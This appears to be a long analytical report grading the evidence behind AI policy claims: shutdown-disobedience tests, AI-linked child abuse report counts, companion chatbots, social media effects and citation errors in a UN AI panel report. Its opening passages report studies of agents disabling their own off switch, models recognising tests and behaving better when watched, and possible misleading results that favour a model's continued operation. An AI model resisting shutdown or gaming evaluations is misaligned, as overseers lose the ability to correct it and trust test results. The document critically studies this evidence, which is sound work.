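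Such tests have two design problems. First, a model told both to finish a job and to accept being switched off has conflicting instructions, and its behaviour may reflect confusion about which takes priority. Second, the tests can look artificial. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model treats a scenario as fiction, its misbehaviour there may reveal little about how it would treat a real customer's files.

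But the same finding could mean that the tests understate the problem. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, and the UN panel worries that models could produce misleading results that favour their continued operation. Artificial test conditions therefore weaken the evidence, but they don't show that models are safer in ordinary use than in tests.

The conflicting instructions are also defensible, because users often give muddled orders, and an agent that responds by disabling its own off switch is a problem whatever the cause. But this defence works only if researchers repeat the test with clear instructions and report both results, since confusion needs a different remedy from defiance.

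"May do so in use" could mean that disobedience is possible or that it happens often enough to matter. One reproducible case would show that it is possible, so the grade in the table applies to the stronger claim.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High | Researchers control the conditions and can vary one instruction at a time |
| Risk of bias | Down 1 | Researchers look for situations that provoke disobedience, and some instructions conflict |
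| Inconsistency | None | The tests differ too much for anyone to compare their rates |
| Indirectness | Down 2 | The situations are invented, and models increasingly recognise them |
| Imprecision | None | Researchers can repeat a test as often as they like |
| Publication bias | None | Striking failures may be likelier to reach print, but the grade cannot fall further |
| **Grade** | **Very low** | |

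The panel also says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. That is true, but it would also be true of an agent that disobeyed once in a billion tasks. Better evidence would be a count of violations over a known number of real tasks. The companies that run the agents hold most of the records needed for that count.

### Stanford's three questions

The wording of the claim changed the grade in all three cases. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief for policymakers, offers a quicker way to catch a claim that is broader than its evidence. It recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what the researchers tested, and whether the two match.

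Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Some AI developers have cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues compare the test with three increasingly broad claims.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Does the test support it? |
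|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | For the most part |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only with more evidence, such as open-ended questions and other fields |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Largely not; the test would have to cover more kinds of reasoning and predict results outside science |

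They decide whether a claim and a test match by asking whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the ability it is meant to measure, and holds up in other settings. They also ask what happens when people act on the result. Much of this applies GRADE's indirectness criterion to AI in more detail. The question about measuring the right ability is an addition, because "reasoning" is an abstraction that no test measures directly, whereas a medical outcome such as death needs no interpretation.

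A parliamentary researcher could ask the three questions in an hour, and asking them would have revealed the problem with the sentence about one AI agent finding 77% of the flaws in real software. But the questions don't test whether a result could be due to chance. The biology trial, for example, closely matches a claim about mid-2025 models and harmless tasks, but its main result depends on nine people. The scoring is also subjective, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge about their own scores. The check seems best as a first filter, followed by full grading of the claims that pass it and matter to a bill.

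### What transfers to AI, and what does not

The most useful parts of GRADE in these examples were writing down the question, choosing what the certainty refers to, and rating indirectness and imprecision separately. A government can use the separate ratings to decide what research to fund. A larger trial would fix the imprecision in the biology evidence, but not the indirectness that comes from testing old models on harmless tasks. More runs of the same tests would barely improve the evidence on disobedience.

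Inconsistency and publication bias changed none of the grades. GRADE's checks for both are designed for a body of trials, in which results can conflict and a gap in the pattern of results can suggest that some trials are missing. Here there was only one trial of novices and one organisation measuring time horizons, so "none" in the table means that the grader had little to compare, not that the studies agree. A version of GRADE for AI would be more accurate if it used "cannot assess" instead.

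One-off events fit no better, because nobody can calculate a rate from a single breach like the one at Hugging Face.

The biggest difference from medicine is that the thing being studied keeps changing. A drug is the same molecule 20 years after its trial, so new studies add to the old ones. AI companies replace their models within months, and each replacement makes the earlier evidence more indirect. A grade can therefore fall without anyone publishing a new result. At METR's latest doubling time, AI models' time horizon on its software tasks more than triples in six months.

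A grade for an AI claim should therefore include details that a clinical table leaves out: the exact model version, the tools and safeguards in place, the users' training and the dates of testing. It should also indicate whether the evidence probably overstates or understates the capability. For the biology trial, the grade might note that newer models are likely to help more than those tested, but that real projects are likely to be harder than the trial's tasks.

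An assessment should also list important evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a model. METR's staff saw confidential material, and Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

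Finally, a grade needs an expiry date. This matters more for claims that models can't yet do something, because the next release may make them wrong, whereas a claim that a model has done something stays true. An expired grade should count as "unknown", because otherwise people could keep citing an old finding of no large effect as reassurance about new models.

A fixed expiry date would be simple but strict. The last session of the biology trial was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so a grade that expired six months after testing ended would have been valid for four days. It might be better for the grade to expire when a new model clearly beats the tested ones on the biology benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used to choose them. Researchers could then run a smaller trial that randomly assigns novices to the old model or the new one, as METR did with its software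 task, and use the difference to update the earlier result. They would need to count the steps each novice completes, because so few finish the whole sequence.

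## Grading claims about harm to children

Many of the harms in child-safety debates have already happened, unlike an AI-assisted pandemic, but researchers struggle to count them and can rarely run experiments on children. Three claims come up repeatedly: that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is surging, that companion chatbots damage adolescents' mental health, and that social media or screen time harms young people. As before, the grades below are illustrations, and no GRADE panel has checked them.

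### A million reports that were not about AI images

The most quoted figures on abuse material come from the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the United States. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established, runs it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* listed 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It added that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and "contained no actionable information".

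Amazon's reports were about matches to known abuse images in data from the public web, not about AI-generated images. The company scanned the data before training its AI models, comparing files with a database of digital fingerprints called hashes. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in an investigation reprinted as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. Amazon (2026) later told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that checks by hand had confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports as abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, which Amazon retracted.

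These reports ended up in the AI total because the CyberTipline's form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for very different things: a new AI-generated image, a text prompt asking for one, an old photograph that someone uploaded to a chatbot, or an old photograph found in training data. She had interviewed NCMEC about the problem almost a year before.

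By then the misunderstanding had reached Congress. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper published a correction the next day, but the correction said only that the figure also included attempts to create such material.

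Amazon and NCMEC each had information that could have prevented this. Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon's reports would not be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports lacked even the file or its hash, and that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. It also said it was working on a more detailed form, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter.

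### What is left after the correction

Pfefferkorn goes too far in concluding that reports of AI-generated material are "very low-volume" and that there was never a massive increase. The conclusion relies on an NCMEC official's remark that companies other than Amazon sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes", but the official was probably referring to reports about training data. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* excludes Amazon's reports and still gives a total of more than 400,000 for 2025, six times the figure for 2024.

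| What the 2025 reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
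| AI involved in some unknown way | 200,000+ |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. That figure is the sum of the first three rows, and four-fifths of it comes from the third. Without a prompt, it is hard to tell whether a user wanted a new abusive image or had uploaded an existing one. The first two rows, which total about 37,000 reports, are the clearest evidence of people making or seeking such material.

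The figure in the last row has also changed. In March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put it at 133,000, which left the categories about 70,000 short of the total without Amazon. The new figure closes the gap, but NCMEC does not explain the change, and AI's role is now unknown in about half of the reports.

The figures for earlier years are no more reliable. Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If most of them had the box ticked, they made up nearly half of that year's 67,000 AI-linked reports, and nobody has published a corrected figure. The 2023 count is probably too low, because companies could not flag individual files as AI-generated until that October, so any percentage increase since 2023 is probably overstated. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) based its headline on that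 comparison, from 4,700 to 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covered the same figures more carefully, explaining that the number of reports is not the number of unique victims or images.

The checkbox led to an overcount of AI material from one company, but it missed cases from the others. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had flagged just over 11,000. The staff's labels are better evidence than the companies' checkbox entries, and a yearly breakdown of those labels would be more useful to a legislator than the total number of reports.

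The harm itself is not in doubt, since NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material.

### A second count from Britain

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, keeps a separate count. Its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024.

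That modest total combines a sharp rise in videos with an apparent fall in images. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the IWF's video counts as 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512 images for 2025. If these counts are comparable, the number of images must have fallen by about a third in 2025. It then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026.

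Changes in the count may partly reflect changes in detection. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the 2025 items came from user reports, and analysts label an item as AI-generated based on signs such as obvious mistakes in the picture. Better image models make fewer mistakes, so the count could miss more AI-generated items as the technology improves. The IWF describes *Harm without limits* (2026), its full report on the 2025 figures, as based primarily on its internal expertise. The report is valuable evidence of what offenders do, but the IWF did not take a random sample of the internet.

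The table grades two versions of the claim. The first is that hotlines received more AI-generated abuse material in 2025 than in 2023. The second is that the amount in circulation grew several-fold in 2025.

| Step | More received | Several-fold growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High | High | Hotlines counted the reports directly |
| Risk of bias | Down 1 | Down 2 | Companies decide what to report and how to label it |
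| Inconsistency | None | Down 1 | One count rose sixfold in 2025 and the other by 14% |
| Indirectness | None | Down 1 | Reports measure what people detect, not what circulates |
| Imprecision | None | None | These are full counts, not samples |
| Publication bias | Cannot assess | Cannot assess | Nobody outside the companies knows what they left unreported |
| **Grade** | **Moderate** | **Very low** | |

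The first version still holds after the correction because even the 37,000 clearest reports from 2025 are nearly eight times the total for 2023. A minister could therefore say that AI-generated abuse material "has probably increased" in reports to hotlines, but could not say how much it has increased online.

### Two sentences from the United Nations

The UN panel's July 2026 report relies on similar figures. The panel writes that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries "have had their images manipulated for sexualized deepfakes", with the numbers "increasing alarmingly". It cites an issue brief from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The figure comes from a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network against child sexual exploitation.

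UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026) says that at least 1.2 million children "have disclosed" such manipulation in the past year. The panel's word "estimated" is better, since researchers get such a figure by surveying a sample and scaling up. But the panel leaves out "in the past year", so a reader can't tell whether the figure covers one year or a whole childhood. A survey about a single year also can't show an increase. Children can report only the manipulation they know about, so the true number could be higher.

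In its second sentence, the panel says that AI-generated abuse material "has proliferated rapidly", citing the IWF's count of 8,000 images and videos. The count is correct, but the total rose by 14%, which is weak support for "rapidly" and weaker support for the panel's later claim that the material is "increasing exponentially". At 14% a year, the total would take more than five years to double. The jump in videos would have supported the panel's claims much better.

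Both sources also campaign for new laws. In the statement accompanying its brief, UNICEF urged all governments to criminalise AI-generated abuse material, and the IWF wants the EU to do the same. That doesn't make their counts wrong, and few other organisations could produce them. The problem is that the panel puts accurate numbers next to trends they don't show, which is a mild form of citation distortion.

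### Companion chatbots and adolescents

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best-known case against one involves a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The UN panel recounts that when the boy told the chatbot he was in severe distress, it stayed in character and did not suggest professional help.

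Messages like these are strong evidence of what a product did but much weaker evidence of what caused a death, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. The panel is inconsistent on this point. Its text says that lawsuits allege chatbots contributed to self-harm and suicide, but its heading is "Fatalities linked to sycophancy" (a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user).

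Surveys show how many adolescents might be exposed. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey that the panel cites, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. A legislator can infer from this that any effect could reach millions of people, but not whether the effect is good or bad. Even a survey that found more depression among heavy users would not establish whether chatbots caused the depression or depressed teenagers were more likely to seek them out.

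Company data also lack a comparison group. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With hundreds of millions of users, that is a very large number of people in danger, and a good reason to test how the system responds to them. But the figure can't show that ChatGPT causes such thoughts. The panel's statistic, that studies document harmful responses in "9% of interactions", is even harder to use, because the panel doesn't say which chatbots the researchers tested or what counted as harmful.

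The main randomized trials of chatbots tested adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one of the largest, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. News coverage concentrated on the finding that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so that finding is observational even though the trial was randomized. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

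Other experiments have found both benefits and harms. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved adults' loneliness about as well as talking to a person did, at least over short periods. In 2026 Myra Cheng and colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship. The same product could have both effects, comforting people in the short term and making their friendships worse over a year. Neither study measured depression or self-harm in teenagers.

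The claim graded here is that companion chatbots worsen adolescents' mental health on average.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Low | The evidence on adolescents is mostly observational |
| Risk of bias | Down 1 | Unhappy teenagers may use chatbots more |
| Inconsistency | Cannot assess | Few studies measure the same outcome |
| Indirectness | Down 1 | The trials tested adults over days or weeks, often with general chatbots |
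| Imprecision | Cannot assess | No pooled estimate exists to judge |
| Publication bias | Cannot assess | The companies hold most of the usage data |
| **Grade** | **Very low** | |

"Very low" here means that nobody knows the average effect, not that the effect is small. An average could also obscure the cases that worry parents most. If chatbots slightly cheered up most teenagers and badly harmed a few, a trial could show an average benefit. A legislature concerned with those few would do better to ask how often chatbots fail users in crisis, which testers can measure without recruiting children.

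### Social media and screen time

Formal reviews of screens and social media are much further along, and their assessments of the evidence differ less than one would expect from the public debate. In 2019 the World Health Organization used GRADE for its guidelines on children under five. It recommended no screen time for babies under one and at most an hour a day for children aged two to four. These recommendations were strong, but it rated the certainty of the evidence behind them as very low, a combination that GRADE normally discourages. The combination is easier to defend here because following the advice has little downside and children can spend the time sleeping or playing actively instead. But a politician who cites the guideline as proof of harm is mistaking a strong recommendation for strong evidence.

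The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population, though they described ways in which it could harm or help individuals. In 2023, the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had looked at much the same research and warned that no one could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. The two statements are compatible because evidence can be too weak to establish either harm or safety.

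Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, makes the best-known case for harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most studies find small or no associations, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media differently. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents.

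Haidt's side has two good objections to that figure. It combines boys with girls and television with Instagram, so it could understate the effect on girls who use social media heavily. It also compares individuals, but some of the harm may fall on whole groups. A girl who quits Instagram while all her friends stay may feel worse, even if all of them would be happier without it.

Natural experiments can capture such group effects. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's gradual expansion from one American college to another, starting in 2004. After Facebook reached their college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms. This average effect is small, though it might matter across a whole population. However, the students were young adults, and Facebook then had no endless feed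 of short videos.

Most trials test what happens when people stop using something. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 American adults to take part in two experiments on leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Compared with leaving for one week, leaving for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The benefit from leaving Instagram seemed to be mainly among women under 25, which fits Haidt's account, but the researchers described that analysis as exploratory.

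Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments on social media and mental health found an average effect close to zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that it combined very short breaks from social media, which can cause something like withdrawal, with longer ones, which tend to help. The objection is plausible, but they chose how to divide the trials after seeing the results.

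At least one trial has included children. Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) had 89 Danish families, which included 181 children and adolescents, either carry on as usual or cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. The children's behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation, a much larger effect than in the adult trials. But every family knew which group it was in, and because the trial restricted nearly all screens, it can't isolate the effect of social media.

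The claim graded here is that social media slightly worsens adolescents' mental health on average.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High | The evidence includes several randomized trials |
| Risk of bias | Down 1 | Participants know that they have quit, and they rate their own mood |
| Inconsistency | None | Short trials conflict, but longer ones and the college study agree on a small harm |
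| Indirectness | Down 1 | Most participants were adults, and quitting differs from never starting |
| Imprecision | None | The largest trials are precise enough to detect small effects |
| Publication bias | Cannot assess | Nobody has a complete list of the small trials |
| **Grade** | **Low** | |

Ferguson would presumably lower the grade another level, to very low, for inconsistency. Haidt would object that the claim should be about heavy use by girls or about whole peer groups.

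### Studying children without exposing them to harm

Trials on children face practical problems besides the ethical bar on assigning teenagers to heavy use. Parents have to consent, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The most serious outcomes are also too rare to study in a trial. If one teenager in 10,000 died by suicide each year, a year-long trial with 10,000 teenagers would have one death on average.

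Researchers can stay within ethical limits by assigning less exposure instead of more, as the Danish trial did. They can also test Haidt's point about peer groups directly by randomizing whole schools or year groups, so that friends change their habits together. New laws also offer natural experiments. Australia's age limit for social media has applied since December 2025, but to measure its effect, researchers will need good data from before that date and comparable countries without a limit.

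Companies could run the most informative studies of chatbots. When a company has a new protection for teenagers, such as a limit on session length or a better response to talk of suicide, it could introduce it for a random half of them first. Nobody would get less protection than before, and an independent team could compare the groups. This approach is better suited to measures whose benefit is uncertain, because delaying a protection for half of the teenagers would be unethical if the company already had good reason to think it saves lives.

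Claims about abuse material need better counts rather than trials. Each year, human reviewers could check a random sample of the reports marked "Generative AI" and publish the share that involve AI-generated images. The sample can be small. At the error rate Amazon eventually found, a sample of 200 of its reports would have contained about one confirmed case of abuse material, so staff could have noticed the problem before anyone cited the total in Congress.

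## Sources that do not say what they are cited for

Grading a study correctly and publishing the reasons does not help a legislator who reads an inaccurate account of it. Someone drafting a briefing can drop a "may" or omit whom the researchers studied. Researchers call this a quotation error, meaning that the source is real but doesn't support the claim. The mistaken 77% figure for one AI agent is an example. Citation distortion is a broader pattern in which the way people cite a claim gives it more authority than the data behind it deserve. It can happen even when every citation is accurate.

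### How a belief about muscle disease spread

The most detailed study of citation distortion comes from medicine. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β-amyloid and are injured by it. This protein is known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had described the belief as likely or as fact.

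Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 766 papers in English that might mention β-amyloid or two related molecules in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the belief. He copied out every relevant statement and its references, then noted which papers contained data on the question and whether each citation supported the belief, criticised it or was neutral. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Greenberg then built a network in which each paper is a point and each of 675 citations is an arrow from one paper to another. He counted more than 220,000 separate paths along these arrows that supported the belief.

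Those paths led to very little data. Greenberg ranked the papers with a method like the one search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Only four of the top ten contained data on the question. All four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none reported how many muscle fibres were affected. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

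Greenberg attributes the belief's success to three mechanisms, one of which is citation bias, or ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to these data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also published two of the critical ones, and its researchers never again cited the data in one of them. Nobody had refuted the critical papers. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors acknowledged both sides, five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

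Amplification means supporting a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. For one claim, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, but chains of supportive citations grew 777-fold, because papers increasingly cited reviews that cited other reviews. One review lay on 63% of these chains, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%.

Invention includes citing a hypothesis as if it were a fact. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later authors cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. In GRADE's terms, they in effect raised the rating from low to high without doing an experiment. Of the 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing.

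Some authors also reversed a source's meaning. One team found none of the protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the belief, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Greenberg also examined nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and found citation bias or invention in eight.

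The study doesn't settle whether the belief is true, since Greenberg did no experiments on it. It also covers only one belief, and another reader might have classified some statements differently. But researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes "mutual citation amongst authors with shared beliefs" in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In research on risks, the bias can also favour alarming results, so a grader can't assume that it makes a risk look smaller. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from this chemical, which is used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to attract citations as papers that did not.

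### Six imaginary papers

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose researchers want to know whether AI homework helpers weaken pupils' memory.

| Paper | What its authors did | Papers they cite | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tested 30 pupils | None | The tools may weaken memory |
| B | Tested 400 pupils | None | We found no effect |
| C | Reviewed the field | A | Evidence suggests that the tools weaken memory |
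| D | Built a computer model that assumes the effect | A, C | The tools weaken memory |
| E | Reviewed the field again | C, D | Several studies show that the tools weaken memory |
| F | Wrote a report for a ministry | C, D, E | A large body of research shows that the tools weaken memory |

A minister who checks F's references will find three real papers that all contain the claim. Six citation paths lead from F back to A, and none leads to B. Five papers support the claim and one opposes it, but the five together use data from 30 pupils, compared with 400 in the opposing paper. This could happen without anyone lying, because each author could have trusted a published source.

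The minister could find out how thin the support is by asking whether each reference reports its own data on pupils' memory. That would lead the minister back to A, but finding B would require a new search.

### A letter of five sentences

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Porter and Jick. They reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 inpatients, of whom about a third had received opioids, according to a BMJ editorial by Becker and a colleague. Because it covered only inpatients, the letter was very indirect evidence about people who take painkillers at home for months.

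In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues examined the 608 later citations of the letter. According to Inverse, 439 of them (72%) cited it to support the safety of prescribing opioids. *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*, in The Cullman Times, reports that nearly 500 articles did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations increased after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market in 1995.

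Leung and colleagues believed this pattern "contributed to the North American opioid crisis" by easing prescribers' worries about addiction. That is plausible, but a citation count can't show how many doctors changed what they prescribed.

Some news coverage of the study misstated its sources, the same kind of mistake the study had documented. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reported that misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing, a stronger claim than Leung and colleagues had made. Inverse summarised the letter as a claim about patients with chronic pain, although Porter and Jick had written about hospital patients. The journal has since attached a warning to the letter, 37 years after publishing it, a step that Becker calls unprecedented.

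### How often citations fail

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims with a reference attached. An estimated 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

| Error | Example or meaning | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mention the condition | 8.0% |
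| Minor | "42 patients", where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients | 7.8% |
| Secondary | Citing a review for a result that another team produced | 5.3% |
| Any error | | 16.9% |

The rates don't add up because they come from different sets of studies.

In most of the studies, two people independently compared each claim with its source, using set definitions of an error. This still involves judgement, but the checkers usually agreed, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that measured agreement. Agreement was much higher than Hartling and colleagues found for GRADE ratings, so a government that found grading too subjective could still check citations fairly reliably.

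Quotation accuracy has not improved since the 1980s. The same researchers' 2015 review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, gave a higher total error rate, 25.4%, because it counted quotations differently. Authors often cite one reference several times, and many studies had reported only how many references they checked. Baethge and Jergas now estimate the number of quotations in those studies, which lowers the rate. When they recalculated the older studies in the same way, the rate was 17.0%.

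Error rates vary widely between studies, and the results suggest that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. A journal's prestige is a poor guide to its accuracy. An error doesn't prove that the claim is false, but in an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message and only 5% to be negligible.

*MyCites* cites a study of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the sources did not support the claim at all. That is close to the rate of major errors in medicine.

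The studies mostly checked research articles, so their rates may not hold for AI policy documents. If the medical rate did hold, a report with 400 cited claims would contain about 32 that its sources did not support at all. Measuring the real rate would require two people to check a random sample of claims from AI policy documents. Baethge and Jergas include an audit of documents on mental health policy, so the method can work on policy documents. *Does citation matter?* instead recorded the purpose of each citation in 86 documents on childhood obesity in New South Wales, and whether the citation stood alone. Individual errors found by critics can't replace an audit, because critics choose claims that look wrong, but they show how errors get into AI policy documents.

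### Errors in the UN panel's report

The most serious error concerns elections. The United Nations panel writes that deepfakes of candidates have "heavily influenced" elections in some documented cases. Its only source for this is the Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, which begins by stating that AI did not disrupt the 2024 US election. The analysis describes deepfakes, such as robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote, and warns that they erode trust. But it reports that "no direct, quantifiable impact on election outcomes has been identified" in elections around the world.

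The source therefore supports the claim that people have used deepfakes against candidates, but not that the deepfakes heavily influenced elections. Most auditors would probably call this a major error. The panel lists other sources on elections, including one about Romania's annulled vote in 2024, but doesn't cite them for this sentence. Claiming that deepfakes had no influence would also be wrong, and Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* warns against concluding that AI had no effect in 2024. The accurate summary is that nobody has measured the effect.

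In a second error, the panel applies one company's figure to AI developers in general. It writes that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", and cites a post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the figure for Google alone. Other developers may have reached similar levels, and Semafor reports that Meta was aiming to, but Pichai's figure doesn't show that they have. Readers can tell from "reportedly" that the figure may be wrong, but not that it covers a single company. The sentence matters to the panel's argument because the panel goes on to say that AI-written code creates a feedback loop that could speed up AI progress and make loss of control more likely.

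The third case looks more like citation bias. In a box on cyberattacks, the panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found old flaws in widely used software. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that the evidence comes from two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's security programme. It also objects that the panel left out work by the security firm AISLE, which reproduced some of the findings with eight openly available models.

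The first objection is mostly fair. The box gives no reference beside its descriptions of the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, so a reader can't easily tell which source supports them. The blog exaggerates in saying that the box relies entirely on those three sources, because the box also cites an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, though not for what Mythos found.

The second objection is also fair, but the blog overstates it by saying that AISLE's results disprove the panel's account of the OpenBSD flaw. Reproducing a published flaw is easier than discovering it, so the results don't show that Mythos failed to find it. They do weaken the suggestion that only the most advanced models have such abilities. The panel should have mentioned the results, because its mandate is to document scientific disagreement.

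### One report citing another

The UN panel's reference list has 386 entries, but some works appear more than once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is listed twice, once as a web page and once as a preprint, and an earlier update to it has a separate entry. A single volume of OECD school results has three entries. Myra Cheng and colleagues' paper on flattering chatbots has two, and the panel cites both in the same paragraph, so a reader could easily take them for separate studies. The duplication is probably a clerical mistake, since different members may have drafted different parts, but it makes the evidence look broader than it is.

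Deciding when one panel should cite another's report at all is harder, especially as Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other. A useful test from Greenberg is that citing a review amplifies a claim only when authors use the review to support experimental results that someone else reported.

Some of the UN panel's citations of the *International AI Safety Report* are legitimate by that test. For example, the panel cites it for the view that, without independent testing, assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. No single experiment could establish that overall judgement, so a synthesis is a sensible source for it. A good synthesis is also better than a single study when the claim is about what the research shows as a whole, because a writer citing individual studies can pick the convenient ones.

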